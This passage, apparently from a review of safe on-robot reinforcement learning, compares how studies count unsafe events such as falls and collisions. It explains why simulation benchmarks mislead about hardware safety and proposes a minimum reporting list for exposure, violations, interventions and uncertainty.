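| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Franka arm, three tasks | 50 episodes per task | Depends on task, such as hitting a wall | 73% fewer failing steps than without recovery | – | No |
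| *BEE*, 2026 | Three manipulation tasks | – | – | – | Lowest rate among the methods compared | – |
| Dong and colleagues, 2026 | Eight manipulation tasks | 19 minutes per task on average | – | – | Frequent at first, none by the end | – |
| *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, 2025 | Four manipulation tasks | Up to 200 episodes | – | – | Used to guide exploration | – |
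| Menn and colleagues, 2025 | Opel Astra, steering | 2 runs, 28 laps in total | Leaving the path by over 2 m or turning too fast | 0 | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues, 2022 | Unitree A1, three walking and balancing tasks | 45, 29 and 28 minutes | Fall | 0, 0 and fewer than 5 | No manual resets in the first two tasks | No |
| Ha and colleagues, 2020 | Minitaur, walking on flat ground | 3 runs of 1.5 hours | Fall | Not reported on hardware | 0, 0 and 2 manual resets | Trained from scratch |
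| Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2020 | da Vinci surgical robot, avoiding obstacles | 3 runs, hours not reported | Touching an obstacle | Shown only as curves | Not reported | No |

Only three rows include a count of unsafe events, and ranking even those would be a mistake. Shithil and Liu's arm had five events per hour, while Yang and colleagues' robot had none in 45 minutes of walking. But the arm had to push a connector into a socket, where a slight misalignment can produce too much force, and the walking robot started with a controller that already kept it upright. A fall can also do far more damage than a brief excess of force.

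The detection method also affects the count. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize collisions from the surgical robot's joint positions and other readings. Any collision the network missed would not appear in the results.

The most important choice may be whether to count failures during preparation. Shithil and Liu's three sessions with the full method had about 45 unsafe events in total, excluding the 50 failed attempts used to set the thresholds and the 250 used only to study the critic's uncertainty.

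Similarly, if each of the 649 violating steps in the surgical robot's pretraining data were a separate event, including them would reduce the ratio for a run with 99 successes and 9 violations from 10 to 0.15. Leaving these violations out favours the methods with a safety critic, because an unconstrained learner needs no such data. Yang and colleagues do not say how often the real A1 fell while they adjusted their takeover limits on it.

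The rows on large robot models mostly report how well the robot succeeded and how much human help it needed. A robot that needs less help is cheaper to train, but these figures cannot show whether it pressed too hard or damaged a connector during attempts that nobody interrupted.

### Scores from simulation benchmarks

A simulator can record every contact over thousands of episodes without an operator. In Safety Gym's PointGoal task, a simulated robot drives to a goal among vases and hazard zones. Wendl and colleagues describe a cost that rises by 1 at each step for touching a vase, for making one move faster than a small threshold, and for being inside a hazard zone.

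Benchmark scores are useful for comparing algorithms under identical conditions, but they do not predict safety on hardware. A real robot may not detect that it has touched a vase. In a benchmark, a slow touch and a fast crash can have the same cost, and the vases are intact again in the next episode. Benchmarks also often allow far more data than real robots do. To train a cautious policy offline, Wendl and colleagues used 2 million steps from PointGoal but only 25,000 from a real race car.

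A method that is safe in simulation may be unsafe on a real robot. HoneyBadger's gait generator, for example, caused falls only on the real robot. Yang and colleagues used a learned recovery policy in simulation but found that a conventional controller worked better on the real A1. They suspect the conventional controller was less sensitive to simulator errors because it had fewer adjustable settings.

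A method can also reduce unsafe events more on a real robot than in simulation. Compared with the older type of critic, Shithil and Liu's method reduced unsafe events by 30% and 13% in two simulated tasks, but by 57% on the real arm. This shows that percentages from simulation can't be carried over to a real robot, but because the tasks were different, it doesn't show that simulation generally understates the benefit.

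Daneshmand and colleagues leave reducing falls on hardware to future work and state that their method does not replace emergency stops, human supervision or formal safety validation.

According to Stenger and colleagues, controller tuning has no standard benchmark. They have started a small suite called TuneControl and offer guidelines on baselines, metrics and statistical analysis.

### A minimum reporting list

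No row in the table is complete. Much of the missing information would already be in a training log or an operator's notes, so reporting it should cost little compared with the experiment itself. A study of on-robot training should give at least:

- **Exposure:** the hours of robot time, the number of episodes and the number of runs, including any that the researchers abandoned.
- **Definition:** the sensor and threshold that define a violation, how often the sensor is read, and when a continuing failure counts as a new event.
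- **Counts:** the number of violations in each run and when they happened, so that an average doesn't hide one bad run or a dangerous first hour.
- **Severity:** the worst episode, the peak force or impact energy where the robot can measure it, and any damage or repairs.
- **Interventions:** separate counts of human takeovers, manual resets, emergency stops and automatic recoveries, with the reason for each human takeover.
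- **Operators:** how many people supervised the robot, what they were told to prevent, and whether they knew which method was running.
- **Preparation:** violations during demonstrations, pretraining and the tuning of thresholds, even if they were deliberate.
- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval that allows for differences between runs, or an upper limit on the violation rate if the count is zero.
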